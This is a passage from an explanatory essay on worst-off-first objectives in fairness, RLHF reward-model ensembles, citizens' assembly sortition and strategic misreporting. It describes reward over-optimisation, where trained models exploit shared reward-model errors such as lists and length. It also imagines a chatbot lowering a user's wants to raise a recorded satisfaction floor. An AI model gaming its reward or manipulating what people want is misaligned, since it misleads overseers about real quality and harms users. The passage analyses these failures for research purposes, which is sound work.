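- A large gap may be a sign that the model relies on accidental patterns. For example, young film reviewers might use "fast-paced" as praise while older ones don't. A model that works for both groups has to rely on something more dependable.
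- The best-served users write the early reviews and set everyone's expectations, so people who get worse results are more disappointed and lose trust.

The critics prefer the philosopher Kai Nielsen's principle to Rawls's. Nielsen's gives everyone a right to an equal share, after allowing for people's different needs and for what society must invest to stay productive.

These arguments give designers good reasons to watch the gap, but they don't fully support making equality the objective. Strict equality would rank scores of 75% and 75% above 90% and 80%, even though both groups would be worse off. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, people leave because of the errors they experience themselves, so raising the lowest group's accuracy is enough to keep more of its members. The gap matters separately only if people also leave because others are getting better results. The argument about disappointment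 makes that plausible, but surveys of users are needed to find out how often it happens.

### One decision at a time

A worst-off-first rule can also go wrong if a machine applies it to each decision separately. Suppose a committee awards two rounds of scholarships to the same two students:

| | Unequal option | Equal option |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Round 2 | 6, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both rounds together | 8, 7 | 4, 4 |

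If the committee allows inequality only where it helps the worse-off student, it will choose the equal option both times, because the extra money never goes to that student. The students end up with 4 each, whereas the two rejected options together would have given them 8 and 7.

Maximin ranks the options in each round equally, since the lowest award is always 2, while leximin would choose the unequal ones. But leximin also fails if the unequal awards are changed to (1, 5) and (6, 1). Both rules then choose equality in each round and again produce (4, 4), although the rejected options add up to (7, 6).

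The opposite can happen when the same person keeps coming last. Say a lender and an employer each have to choose between (5, 9) and (9, 4) for the same two people. Each picks (5, 9), which has the higher floor, so the two people's totals are 10 and 18. If one of them had picked (9, 4), the totals would have been 14 and 13. Both organisations would report the best floor available to them, and neither could tell from its own data that the first person came last in both decisions.

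Philosophers have studied this problem more generally. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, point out that two distributions can each be fair on their own but unfair together, and that the unfairness of two distributions can cancel out. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that applying Rawls's difference principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. Rawls would have agreed, since he meant the principle to apply to the basic structure of society as a whole.

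This matters more when the decisions are closely connected. Losses tend to even out if different people come last in different decisions, but they probably won't if many organisations use the same credit score.

### Scales that miss what matters

Sen's objection also shows how a machine can help the wrong person. Imagine three people with incomes of 100, 100 and 80. One of those on 100 uses a wheelchair and has to spend 40 on transport and equipment that the others don't need, which leaves 60 for everything else. Measured by income alone, the person on 80 is the worst-off. Giving that person another 10 raises the recorded floor to 90, but the real floor stays at 60.

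A designer who tries to avoid this by asking people how satisfied they are will get answers that depend partly on what people hope for, and hopes can fall. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term adaptive preferences for wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. Sen and Nussbaum argued that people who have long been poor or oppressed may report being fairly content because they have stopped expecting anything better.

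Suppose satisfaction is the share of what a person wants that they actually have. Ana has 10 and wants 40, so her satisfaction is 25%. Ben has 40 and wants 80, so his is 50%. If a chatbot persuades Ana to want only 15, her satisfaction rises to 67%, Ben becomes the least satisfied, and the recorded floor doubles to 50%, even though neither of them has gained anything. For a machine that talks to people all day, changing what Ana wants may be much easier than providing it.

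Lower expectations don't always mean that something has gone wrong. A musician who loses their hearing may come to care about gardening instead and be truly happy again. It would be strange to call this person badly off because they once wanted something else. A measure of satisfaction can't distinguish the musician from Ana, because the difference lies in how their wants changed. Rawls's primary goods avoid this problem, since an income of 10 counts as 10 whatever Ana hopes for, but they bring back the problem of the wheelchair user.

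### When the gauge is a reward model

RLHF trains an AI to maximise a reward model's score, which always contains some error. Researchers call it over-optimisation when training keeps raising that score after the true quality of the answers has stopped improving or begun to fall.

Searching for the highest score makes these errors worse. Suppose a language model writes 32 answers that are all equally good for the worst-off group, and the reward model's scores are typically off by one point. The highest-scoring answer will appear about 2.1 points better than average, or about 3.2 points better if there are 1,000 answers. A maximin objective applies this search to the group with the lowest score, which is often a small group whose reward model was trained on little data.

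Weakening the drift penalty also increases the damage. Under the formula given earlier, if the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the answer's weight is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on an imperfect one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the penalty weight.

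One defence trains several reward models on the same preferences and gives each answer the lowest of their scores. The formula is maximin again, but here the minimum runs over several estimates of the same thing, whereas in MaxMin-RLHF each reward model stands for a different group of people. An invented example shows when it works:

| Answer | True quality | Scores from three reward models | Mean | Minimum |
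|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Y | 1 | 8.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Z | 1 | 5.0, 5.2, 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Only one model overrates Y, so the minimum correctly ranks X above Y, while the mean does not. All three models overrate Z, and Z ranks first on either measure.

#### Early success

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the minimum score from five reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement. In one set of tests, the program wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They saw no over-optimisation with the minimum, but the mean of the five scores did lead to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Combining five models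 improved the final answers by up to about 30% compared with using one, and by up to about 75% with the wrong labels.

In reinforcement learning, using the minimum score across several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Adding a drift penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss in quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and its answers were noticeably worse.

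*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds on this idea by taking a similar minimum in a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

#### Shared errors

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using preferences from real people. Comparisons between answers don't fix a zero point for the scores, so the researchers first gave the reward models a common zero point by adding a small penalty that pulled each pair of scores towards a sum of zero.

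They also varied whether the five models shared their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, or were pretrained separately. When a single reward model was used to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the original model's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. Using the minimum score did slightly better than the mean for the smaller models on this task, but the researchers found it inferior overall to the other ways of combining scores.

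Even reward models that were pretrained separately shared errors. In the human preference data, about 8% of answers from a helpful assistant contained lists, and people did not prefer those answers more often. After training, about half of the answers had lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is a safe way to avoid mistakes. The individual reward models all encouraged the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues measured these effects using the mean of the models' scores, but taking the minimum can't correct an error that every model makes.

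Training itself leads the language model towards answers on which reward models are likely to fail together. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, sorted answers by whether they contained word choices unsupported by the reward model's training data. The reward model picked the better of two answers 75.9% of the time when the word choices were supported, but only 58.1% when they weren't, where guessing would give 50%. Answers with unsupported word choices became more common during training.

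Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that training on a combination of reward models gives a result close to training on the true reward, provided the models' errors are unbiased. Combining models doesn't remove errors they share. The theorem also supports averaging the models more than taking their minimum, because unbiased errors cancel in an average, while the lowest of several estimates falls further below the truth as the number of estimates grows.

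#### How much five judges are worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how far averaging helps. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

If five judges' scores are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is a fifth of one judge's variance. With a correlation of 0.65 it is 72%, so the five judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

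They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose five judges all give an answer 5. The scores would be the same whether its true quality is 5 or its true quality is 1 and every judge overrates it by 4. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good. Someone has to check the answer against an outside source, such as a solution known to be correct.

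School mathematics problems allow that check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was right for 44 of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest minimum score across the judges gave a right answer for 13 problems, choosing the highest mean score gave one for 12, and following the best single judge gave one for nine. The one-problem difference between the minimum and the mean could easily be chance. Both rules selected a wrong answer for more than two-thirds of the 44 problems.

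A designer could try to guard against shared errors by taking the minimum over far more than five possible rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains programs against the worst reward that still correlates with the measured one to a chosen degree. Without further limits on the reward, however, the minimum doesn't help to choose between programs that ever do something outside the known data, because, as the paper notes, they all look equally bad in the worst case.

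Taking the lowest score across reward models and then across groups adds another distortion. If five reward models have independent errors of typical size $s$, the lowest of their scores falls about $1.16s$ below the truth on average. A small group whose reward models have errors of two points will look 2.3 points worse off than it is, while a large group with errors of half a point will look only 0.6 points worse off. The small group may therefore count as the worst-off when it isn't. If it does, collecting enough data to make its reward models as accurate as the large group's would raise the recorded floor by up to 1.7 points, even if the language model's answers stayed the same.

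## Misreporting to exploit the rule

Under a worst-off-first rule, people can gain by looking worse off than they are, or by posing as someone whose inclusion would help the badly off. Citizens' assemblies are a useful case to study because many organisers use leximin to set each volunteer's chance of a seat, and anyone with the list of volunteers can calculate how much a particular lie would improve that chance. A seat can matter a great deal. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, mention the Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion, which led to changes in the constitution.

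### Why volunteers' chances differ

The organisers of an assembly invite a random sample of the population. Those who accept join a pool of volunteers and report details such as their age, gender, education and area. An algorithm then draws the panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas that make the panel resemble the population. Some groups volunteer much more readily than others, so people in the pool from groups that rarely volunteer need a higher chance of selection than everyone else.

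Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ten-person panel on climate policy. In the population, 20% are less concerned about climate change and 80% are more concerned, so the groups get two and eight seats respectively. But only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. Each of the other 96 has an 8/96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. If one of them claims to be less concerned, five people then compete for two seats, and that person's chance rises to 2/5, or 40%.

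This lowers the chances of the four volunteers who really are less concerned from 50% to 40%. The panel still has two members recorded as less concerned, but on average only 1.6 of them really are.

Any algorithm that fills the quotas and treats people with the same answers alike would produce the same chances, so leximin isn't the cause in this case. Flanigan and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can both keep the panel representative and remove every reason to lie, so they ask how much a liar can gain under different rules.

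Recruiting more volunteers usually reduces the gain from lying. With ten times as many people of each kind, a more concerned volunteer has a 0.8% chance of a seat if they are honest and a 4.9% chance if they lie. But recruiting doesn't help if the scarce group stays the same size, as in an example from de Azevedo and Gölz. Suppose a panel needs nine city residents and one rural resident, and the pool has ten city residents and 990 rural ones. Under any rule that gives the same chance to volunteers who report the same traits, a rural volunteer has a 0.1% chance of a seat but could raise it to 9/11, or 82%, by claiming to live in the city.

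### From no chance to certainty

Flanigan and colleagues prove that leximin can make the problem much worse. A small version of their example shows how. A panel of ten must have five city and five rural residents, and also five older and five younger people. The pool of 100 contains:

- 10 younger city residents
- 10 older rural residents
- 80 older city residents

No younger rural residents have volunteered, so the panel can't include any older city residents, who are the largest group of volunteers. The panel has five older members and five rural members, and older rural residents count towards both totals, so it must have as many older city residents as younger rural residents. All 80 older city residents therefore have no chance under any algorithm, and the other 20 volunteers have a 50% chance each.

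Now suppose one of the 80 claims to be a younger rural resident. A valid panel can include this person together with one of the other 79 older city residents, plus four people from each of the two smaller groups. If the liar's chance of selection is $q$, the others' chances are

$$\text{older city residents: } \frac{q}{79} \qquad\qquad \text{everyone else: } \frac{5-q}{10}$$

The lowest chance is $q/79$, which rises with $q$, so leximin sets $q$ to 1. The liar goes from no chance to a guaranteed seat. The 79 honest older city residents get a 1.3% chance each, and the other 20 volunteers' chances drop from 50% to 40%.

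This happens because leximin raises the lowest chances without regard to the highest ones. It allows any increase in the liar's chance if that slightly raises the chances of 79 others. A larger pool makes no difference. With ten times as many volunteers of each kind, one liar would still be certain of a seat.

Several liars can take over much of the panel. If four of the 80 tell the same lie, all four are certain to get seats, and each brings in another older city resident. The panel is perfectly balanced according to the records, but it actually has nine city residents and one rural resident, and nine older people and one younger person. Flanigan and colleagues prove that a group of liars almost half the size of the panel can skew it this way, with each liar gaining a seat for their true group. They prove the same result for an objective that maximises the product of everyone's chances.

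These liars know who else has volunteered, and nobody checks their answers. Organisers could ask for proof of age or address, but they can't verify how worried someone is about the climate.

### Tests on eight real pools

Flanigan and colleagues also tested leximin on eight real pools, which had 161 to 1,727 volunteers and four to seven questions on the form. They copied each pool several times over to see whether a larger one would help, and they tried three kinds of lie:

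- The volunteer gives one false answer, whichever helps most.
- The volunteer gives the most underrepresented answer to every question.
- The volunteer copies the combination of answers that has the highest chance in the honest pool.

Under leximin, the first two lies could still bring very large gains in the enlarged pools. The third became less useful as the pool grew, because the group the liar joined grew too. The second lie is probably the most worrying in practice, since the liar needs only a rough idea of who tends not to volunteer. But in two of the eight pools, it would have harmed nearly everyone who tried it.

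In all eight pools, no volunteer had the combination of the most underrepresented answers, just as the example had no younger rural residents. Copying a pool keeps such combinations missing, while real recruitment would probably fill some of them, so the tests may overstate how vulnerable leximin would be with more volunteers. The tests also used a simplified version of the selection problem in which the quotas hold on average. Flanigan and colleagues expect roughly similar results with exact quotas, but warn that the worst cases could be even worse. They measured how much a volunteer could gain by lying, but not how many volunteers actually lie.

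### Keeping the highest chances down

Since the trouble comes from very high chances, Flanigan and colleagues tried objectives that penalise them. If the panel has $k$ seats and the pool has $n$ volunteers, the average chance is $k/n$. Their objectives minimise the distance from this average,

$$\sum_i \left|\pi_i - \frac{k}{n}\right|^p$$

where $\pi_i$ is person $i$'s chance. A larger $p$ penalises the most extreme chances more heavily. As $p$ grows without limit, the objective becomes, in effect, to minimise the highest chance that anyone has.

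They prove that a liar's gain is at most of the order of $k/n^{1-1/p}$ if the groups needed to fill a valid panel grow along with the pool. When $p$ is 2, making the pool 100 times larger cuts this limit to a tenth. When the objective is to minimise the highest chance, the same increase cuts the limit to a hundredth, and no rule can guarantee a faster rate of decline.

Setting $p$ to 2 left at least one volunteer in each of the eight pools with no chance of being selected, and so did minimising the highest chance. Leximin became popular because it avoids this where possible.

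Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose an objective called Goldilocks that penalises both extremes. It minimises

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{k/n} + \frac{k/n}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

The score gains 5 if the highest chance is five times the average, and another 5 if the lowest chance is a fifth of the average. A designer can weight the second term to give more or less protection to the people at the bottom.

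The formula helps when one group can sit on the panel only alongside a much smaller one, as with the older city residents and the liar. A group of $c$ liars can force some people's chances to be about $c$ times as high as others'. Under leximin, the lowest chances stay near the average and the highest can reach about $c$ times the average. Goldilocks puts the average in the middle, so the highest chances are about $\sqrt{c}$ times the average and the lowest are about the average divided by $\sqrt{c}$. With 25 liars, ignoring constant factors, the highest chances are about five times the average under Goldilocks, while they can reach about 25 times under leximin.

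The proof assumes that every volunteer fits on at least one valid panel before anyone lies, and that more people share each combination of answers in the pool than the panel has seats. Real pools fall far short of the second condition. In one of the eight that Flanigan and colleagues used, 312 volunteers gave 182 different combinations of answers, and the panel had 35 seats.

Goldilocks still did well on real data. In nine pools, Baharav and Flanigan compared its lowest and highest chances with the best achievable value of each. In seven pools, both were within 10% of the best achievable. In its worst result, the lowest chance was 70% of the best achievable and the highest was 38% above the best achievable, but under leximin the highest was three and a half times the best achievable. In four of the nine pools, leximin's highest chance was already as low as the quotas allowed, so changing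 the objective couldn't reduce it.

### Making every panel equally likely

De Azevedo and Gölz make every valid panel equally likely, rather than trying to equalise people's chances. This is called maximum-entropy selection because entropy measures how random a draw is. In principle, an organiser could select a panel this way by drawing panels at random until one meets all the quotas. That would take far too long for a real assembly, so De Azevedo and Gölz developed a faster method, which found a panel for 78 of 86 real selection problems.

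They prove that a liar's gain again shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, under conditions like those of Flanigan and colleagues but with exact quotas. However, their upper limit on the gain contains a constant that can be enormous. For the pool with the older city residents, the limit is roughly 100 billion divided by the number of volunteers, which is too large to be useful for any real assembly.

The exact chances in that example are much better than the limit. The table shows one liar's chance of getting a seat under each rule as the pool grows and its mix of people stays the same. The last column gives each honest older city resident's chance in the pool of 1,000.

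| Rule | Liar, pool of 100 | Liar, pool of 1,000 | Liar, pool of 10,000 | Honest older city resident, pool of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.125% |
| Maximum entropy | 98% | 68% | 17% | 0.086% |
| Goldilocks | 89% | 28% | 9% | 0.035% |
| Minimise the highest chance | 45% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.006% |

Maximum entropy has a better guaranteed rate than Goldilocks, but in this example it doesn't overtake Goldilocks until the pool reaches about 50,000. As the last column illustrates, any rule that lowers the liar's chance also lowers the combined chances of the 799 honest older city residents. Each one selected for the panel needs the liar as a counterpart, so their combined chances always equal the liar's.

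In real pools, maximum entropy also gives the people least likely to be selected a lower chance than the other two rules do. Across 47 pools, de Azevedo and Gölz found that the lowest chance of a seat averaged 3.4% under maximum entropy, 7.7% under Goldilocks and 8.0% under leximin. The highest chance averaged 91%, 96% and 98%, respectively. In at least half of the pools, somebody was virtually certain of a seat under all three rules.

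Another version of De Azevedo and Gölz's method keeps each person's chance of selection under leximin but otherwise makes the choice of panel as random as possible, which produces more varied panels. A liar's gain depends only on those chances, so this version is as vulnerable to misreporting as leximin. They plan to offer their basic method on Panelot, a website where organisers can already use leximin and Goldilocks.

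### Lying to a preference-trained model

The same kind of problem arises in RLHF when labellers, the people who compare answers, care about how the finished model behaves. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model to raise the lowest reward of any group, assumes that labellers report their preferences truthfully. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example that labellers can gain by misreporting them.

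Suppose answers have two qualities, detail and warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first labeller cares only about detail, and the second cares about both equally. The first labeller can pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeller's true reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |
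| Lowest true reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First labeller's reported reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lowest reward after the lie | 0 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, maximin selects A. After the lie, A appears to give the first labeller nothing, so maximin selects B. The first labeller's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.375. If the model can mix the two answers, it would give B 57% of the time, and the first labeller would still gain from the lie, getting 0.64 on average.

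The first labeller gains by hiding how much they like A, which is the understatement Moulin predicted under egalitarian rules. The example treats each labeller as a separate group. MaxMin-RLHF normally sorts many labellers into a few groups, so one liar among 30 would have less influence, though a group that coordinated its answers could exploit the rule in the same way.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can destroy almost all the value of a trained model, but their proof is for a different method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises the sum of rewards using cautious estimates. Suppose ten labellers would each get 0.1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while an eleventh would get nothing from A and 0.01 from B. The eleventh claims to value B at slightly more than 1 by pretending to care strongly about some quality of B that nobody actually cares about.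 The method then selects B, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.01.

That lie exaggerates a benefit, which can manipulate a rule that maximizes the sum of benefits. It wouldn't work on maximin, because each answer gives somebody nothing both before and after the lie. The result therefore doesn't show that one liar can do comparable damage to MaxMin-RLHF. How much damage a liar could do there is an open question.

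### What a strategyproof method gives up

A designer might respond by requiring a strategyproof method, in which nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the worst-case average reward under any strategyproof method with $k$ labellers is at most about $1/k$ of the best possible.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, if a voting rule uses no randomness, can select at least three options and is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, then one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the dictator values one answer at 1 and another at just under 1. The other nine value the first at 0 and the second at 1. A strategyproof method selects the first answer, for a total reward of 1, when the second would give nearly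 10. The lowest reward is 0 when it could have been nearly 1, so the method also fails by maximin's standard. A similar theorem covers methods that choose at random.

To get round this, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions about what people want and what the model can do. Their method estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each quality of an answer and takes the median for each quality. It then trains the model to score well on those median weights, allowing for errors in the estimates. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three labellers give detail weights of 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2 and the average is 3. If the third claims a weight of 600, the average rises to 201 but the median is still 2.

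If the method had the exact weights, nobody could gain by lying. Because it has to estimate them from comparisons, a small incentive to lie remains, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The guarantee also requires that the comparisons cover the full range of what the model might do, since a lie could push the model in any direction.

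The method requires that each labeller's reward be a weighted sum of known qualities and that the model be able to adjust each quality independently. A language model often can't adjust qualities independently. For example, it can't make an answer much more detailed while making it much shorter.

The median also does not protect the worst-off. It guards against lying by ignoring the strength of extreme preferences, including honest ones. If four labellers give a quality a weight of 1 and the fifth gives it −9, the median is 1, so the model will supply as much of that quality as possible, even though the fifth labeller hates it. Under the average, which is −1, the model would avoid it. The method's guarantee of a high average reward depends on the median being close to the average, which fails when a minority feels strongly.

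### Assigning rooms

People can gain by misreporting even if they only rank the options. *Rawlsian equity* (Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez, 2026) studies how to assign objects such as dormitory rooms when nobody has a prior claim to any of them. It defines a version of worst-off-first that compares people two at a time. If a room is one student's fourth choice and another's second, the student who ranks it fourth has the stronger claim to it, because ending up with a fourth choice is worse. An assignment is fair in this sense if nobody prefers another person's room to their own and has a stronger claim to it. A fixed order, such as one drawn by lottery, settles equal claims.

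A fair assignment always exists, but no rule that always selects one is strategyproof. Suppose three students all rank room 1 first, room 2 second and room 3 last, and the lottery puts them in the order Ana, Ben, Cai. Their claims are equal, so Ana gets room 1, Ben room 2 and Cai room 3.

Ben can get room 1 by pretending that it is only his second choice and that he prefers room 2. The standard procedure for finding a fair assignment then goes as follows:

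1. Ana and Cai apply for room 1, and Ben applies for room 2. Ana wins room 1 because of the lottery.
2. Cai applies for room 2. It is Cai's second choice and supposedly Ben's first, so Cai has the stronger claim and Ben loses it.
3. Ben applies for room 1, which is supposedly his second choice and is Ana's first. He has the stronger claim and takes it from her.
4. Ana applies for room 2 and takes it from Cai because of the lottery. Cai is left with room 3.

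Ben has moved up to the room he really wanted, and this is the only fair assignment under the reported rankings.

This pairwise rule differs from leximin, which would give Ana room 1 and Ben room 2 under Ben's false ranking, since both would appear to have their first choice. But Ekici and colleagues note that two other approaches, which compare whole assignments by how the worst-off person fares, also conflict with strategyproofness.

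Ben can manipulate the procedure because his ranking determines both what he asks for and how strong his claim is. School admissions often use the same procedure with priorities that don't depend on how applicants rank the schools, and applicants there can't gain by misreporting their rankings.

### When a lie spoils the prize

A max-min rule can be strategyproof when it is used to share a computing cluster. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed such a rule in *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), partly because cluster operators had told them about users gaming other systems. At Yahoo, one user noticed that slots for one kind of work were scarce and disguised jobs as another kind. Another company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy, and some users added infinite loops to their programs to make the machines look busy.

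Under dominant resource fairness, each user states how much of each resource a task needs. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction they receive of any one resource, and the rule maximizes the lowest dominant share. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. The first user's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and the second user's tasks each need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The first user can run three tasks, using two-thirds of the memory, and the second can run two, using two-thirds of the processors.

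If the first user claims to need 8 gigabytes per task, the rule gives them 14.4 gigabytes but only 1.8 processors, so they can run 1.8 tasks instead of three. If they claim to need only 2 gigabytes, they get 4.5 processors but 9 gigabytes, enough for 2.25 tasks. Either lie gives them more of one resource than they can use and too little of the other.

This works only if users need resources in fixed proportions and can't use a surplus of any one of them. It also assumes that a user can't pretend to be two people. If the first user opened a second account and honestly reported the same requirements, the two accounts together could run about 4.2 tasks.

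In the cluster, a lie changes what the liar receives and makes it less useful to them. In other cases, a false report can strengthen a person's claim without reducing the value of what they get. A citizens' assembly seat reserved for a younger rural resident is worth just as much to an older person from the city. Ben enjoys room 1 whatever he said about it, and the first labeller gets the full benefit of answer B.

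## Repairs and what each still lets through

Some repairs to a worst-off-first objective change its formula, while others limit what the machine may do or how hard it searches. The table shows which option a machine would select under each of four repairs, assuming the recorded levels are true. The options are A (10, 40, 50, 60, 80), C (five 11s) and D (9, 90, 90, 90, 90).

| Repair | Setting | Option selected |
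|---|---|---|
| Extra weight for the worse-off, using $-1/u^k$ | $k$ below about 1.5 | D |
| | $k$ from about 1.5 to 16.9 | A |
| | $k$ above about 16.9 | C |
| Average of the worst-off fraction | Up to 20.5% of people | C |
| | More than 20.5% | D |
| Guaranteed minimum, then the highest average | 9 or less | D |
| | Above 9, up to 10 | A |
| | Above 10, up to 11 | C |
| Maximin, with nobody losing more than 5 points | Losses measured from A | A |
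| | Losses measured from C | C |

Many people would choose A. Three of the four repairs can select it, but only if somebody picks the right setting. Requiring equal performance for everyone wouldn't help, since it rules out both A and D.

### More weight for the worse-off

In a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Parfit described a view on which "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". On this view, we should sometimes help a badly off person even if we could help someone else more, but a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a loss to the worse-off.

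Suppose half of a population could be at 100 and the other half at 200, or everyone could be at 145. The unequal outcome has the higher average, 150, but someone who holds Parfit's view can prefer the equal one because it helps the people who have less. This differs from valuing equality for its own sake. On Parfit's view, there would be nothing good about a disaster that blinded everyone who could see, even though it would make people more equal.

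Philosophers now call this view prioritarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives its general formula, which puts each person's level through a function that always rises, but more slowly at higher levels, and adds up the results. Each such function produces a different ranking. Moulin's formula, described earlier, supplies a family of them. With its exponent written as $k$, it is

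$$\text{Score}_k(x) = -\sum_i \frac{1}{u_i(x)^k}$$

When $k$ is large, Ana's term makes up almost all of option A's penalty, because she is so far below the others. C therefore beats A when

$$\frac{5}{11^k} < \frac{1}{10^k}, \quad \text{or} \quad 1.1^k > 5$$

This requires $k$ above about 16.9. At that value, a small gain for a person at 10 counts about 60 billion times as much as the same gain for a person at 40.

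A smaller $k$ also removes an abruptness in leximin. Leximin ranks A above B, where everyone has 10, but it would rank B first if Ana's level in A fell to 9.9999. Under any prioritarian formula, a small enough change in people's levels never reverses a definite ranking, a property the encyclopedia calls continuity.

Prioritarianism still lets through harm to one person if enough others gain. At $k = 1$, no gain to a single person at 90, however large, can make up for Ana's fall from 10 to 9. But if a million people at 90 each gained one point, the score would rise even if Ana fell from 10 to 0.01. A program that serves millions of users can easily find a change that helps most of them slightly.

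Prioritarian formulas also have trouble with uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss will put one of two people at 80 and the other at 20. At $k = 1$, that outcome scores the same as both people being at 32. A machine that maximises the expected score would therefore choose 33 for each person with certainty over the toss, even though the toss gives each an expected level of 50. Applying the formula to expected levels avoids this, but then the score doesn't reflect that one person is certain to end up at 20. According to the encyclopedia, no prioritarian rule for uncertain choices avoids both problems.

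### Who sets the exponent?

Parfit thought we must simply use our judgement to decide how much priority to give the worse off, but economists have had to settle on numbers. *A New Distribution Sensitive Index for Measuring Welfare, Poverty, and Inequality* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2023) proposed using the average factor by which people's incomes would have to rise to reach a chosen standard. If the standard is $25 a day, a person on $5 contributes 5 and a person on $50 contributes 0.5. Whatever the standard, the index ranks incomes exactly as the formula above does at $k = 1$.

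Kraay and colleagues chose this exponent partly because the index is easy to explain. The exponent also implies an inequality aversion of 2, on a scale where 0 means caring only about the total, and they cite a study that found an average of 1.92 across countries. The World Bank has adopted the index and now uses a standard of $28 a day.

The US government briefly recommended a gentler formula. In November 2023 it issued guidance that let agencies give more weight to costs and benefits for poorer groups, using an elasticity of 1.4. At that elasticity, which corresponds to $k = 0.4$, a dollar for a group on half the median income counts about 2.6 times as much as one for a group on the median. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) report in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the government rescinded the guidance in February 2025, after an order from the White House (2025), and went back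 to its 2003 version.

The usual justification for such weights is that an extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, a reason a utilitarian can also accept. If we treat the levels in the options as incomes, both official exponents select D. At $k = 1$, D would stay ahead of A until Ana's income fell below about 7.7. The priority these institutions chose is therefore much weaker than maximin's.

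Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that the best policy can change greatly with the exponent. Their method finds a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every exponent between the average and maximin, so decision-makers can compare actual policies instead of picking an exponent directly.

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, show how to estimate the exponent from a policymaker's past decisions, even if those decisions are somewhat inconsistent. Choosing A over both C and D would reveal only that $k$ lies between about 1.5 and 16.9, so the method needs many varied decisions. It also copies the policymaker's priorities whether or not they were fair.

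The exponent has no fixed meaning unless the scale has a meaningful zero. According to a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), a formula with an adjustable exponent needs ratios between levels, which neither maximin nor the sum requires. Adding 10 to every level raises the exponent at which C overtakes A from 16.9 to about 33, but doesn't change how the sum or leximin ranks the options. The choice of zero point therefore partly determines how much priority the worst-off get. Scores from reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers have no natural zero, so an exponent that works for incomes can't simply be reused for them.

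Levels near zero cause another problem. With a standard of $25, a person with a recorded income of five cents a day contributes 500 to the World Bank's index, and a few such records can dominate a country's figure. Income surveys often contain zeros, for example when a household is living off its savings. Kraay and colleagues therefore count every income below 50 cents a day as 50 cents. This floor is sensible in a statistic, but a machine that used the index as its objective could take everything from a person on 50 cents without worsening its score.

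### Averaging the worst-off fraction

Instead of the single worst-off person, a designer can use the average of a fraction of people at the bottom. In finance this kind of average is called conditional value at risk. For the lowest $m$ people, it is

$$\frac{u_{(1)} + u_{(2)} + \dots + u_{(m)}}{m}$$

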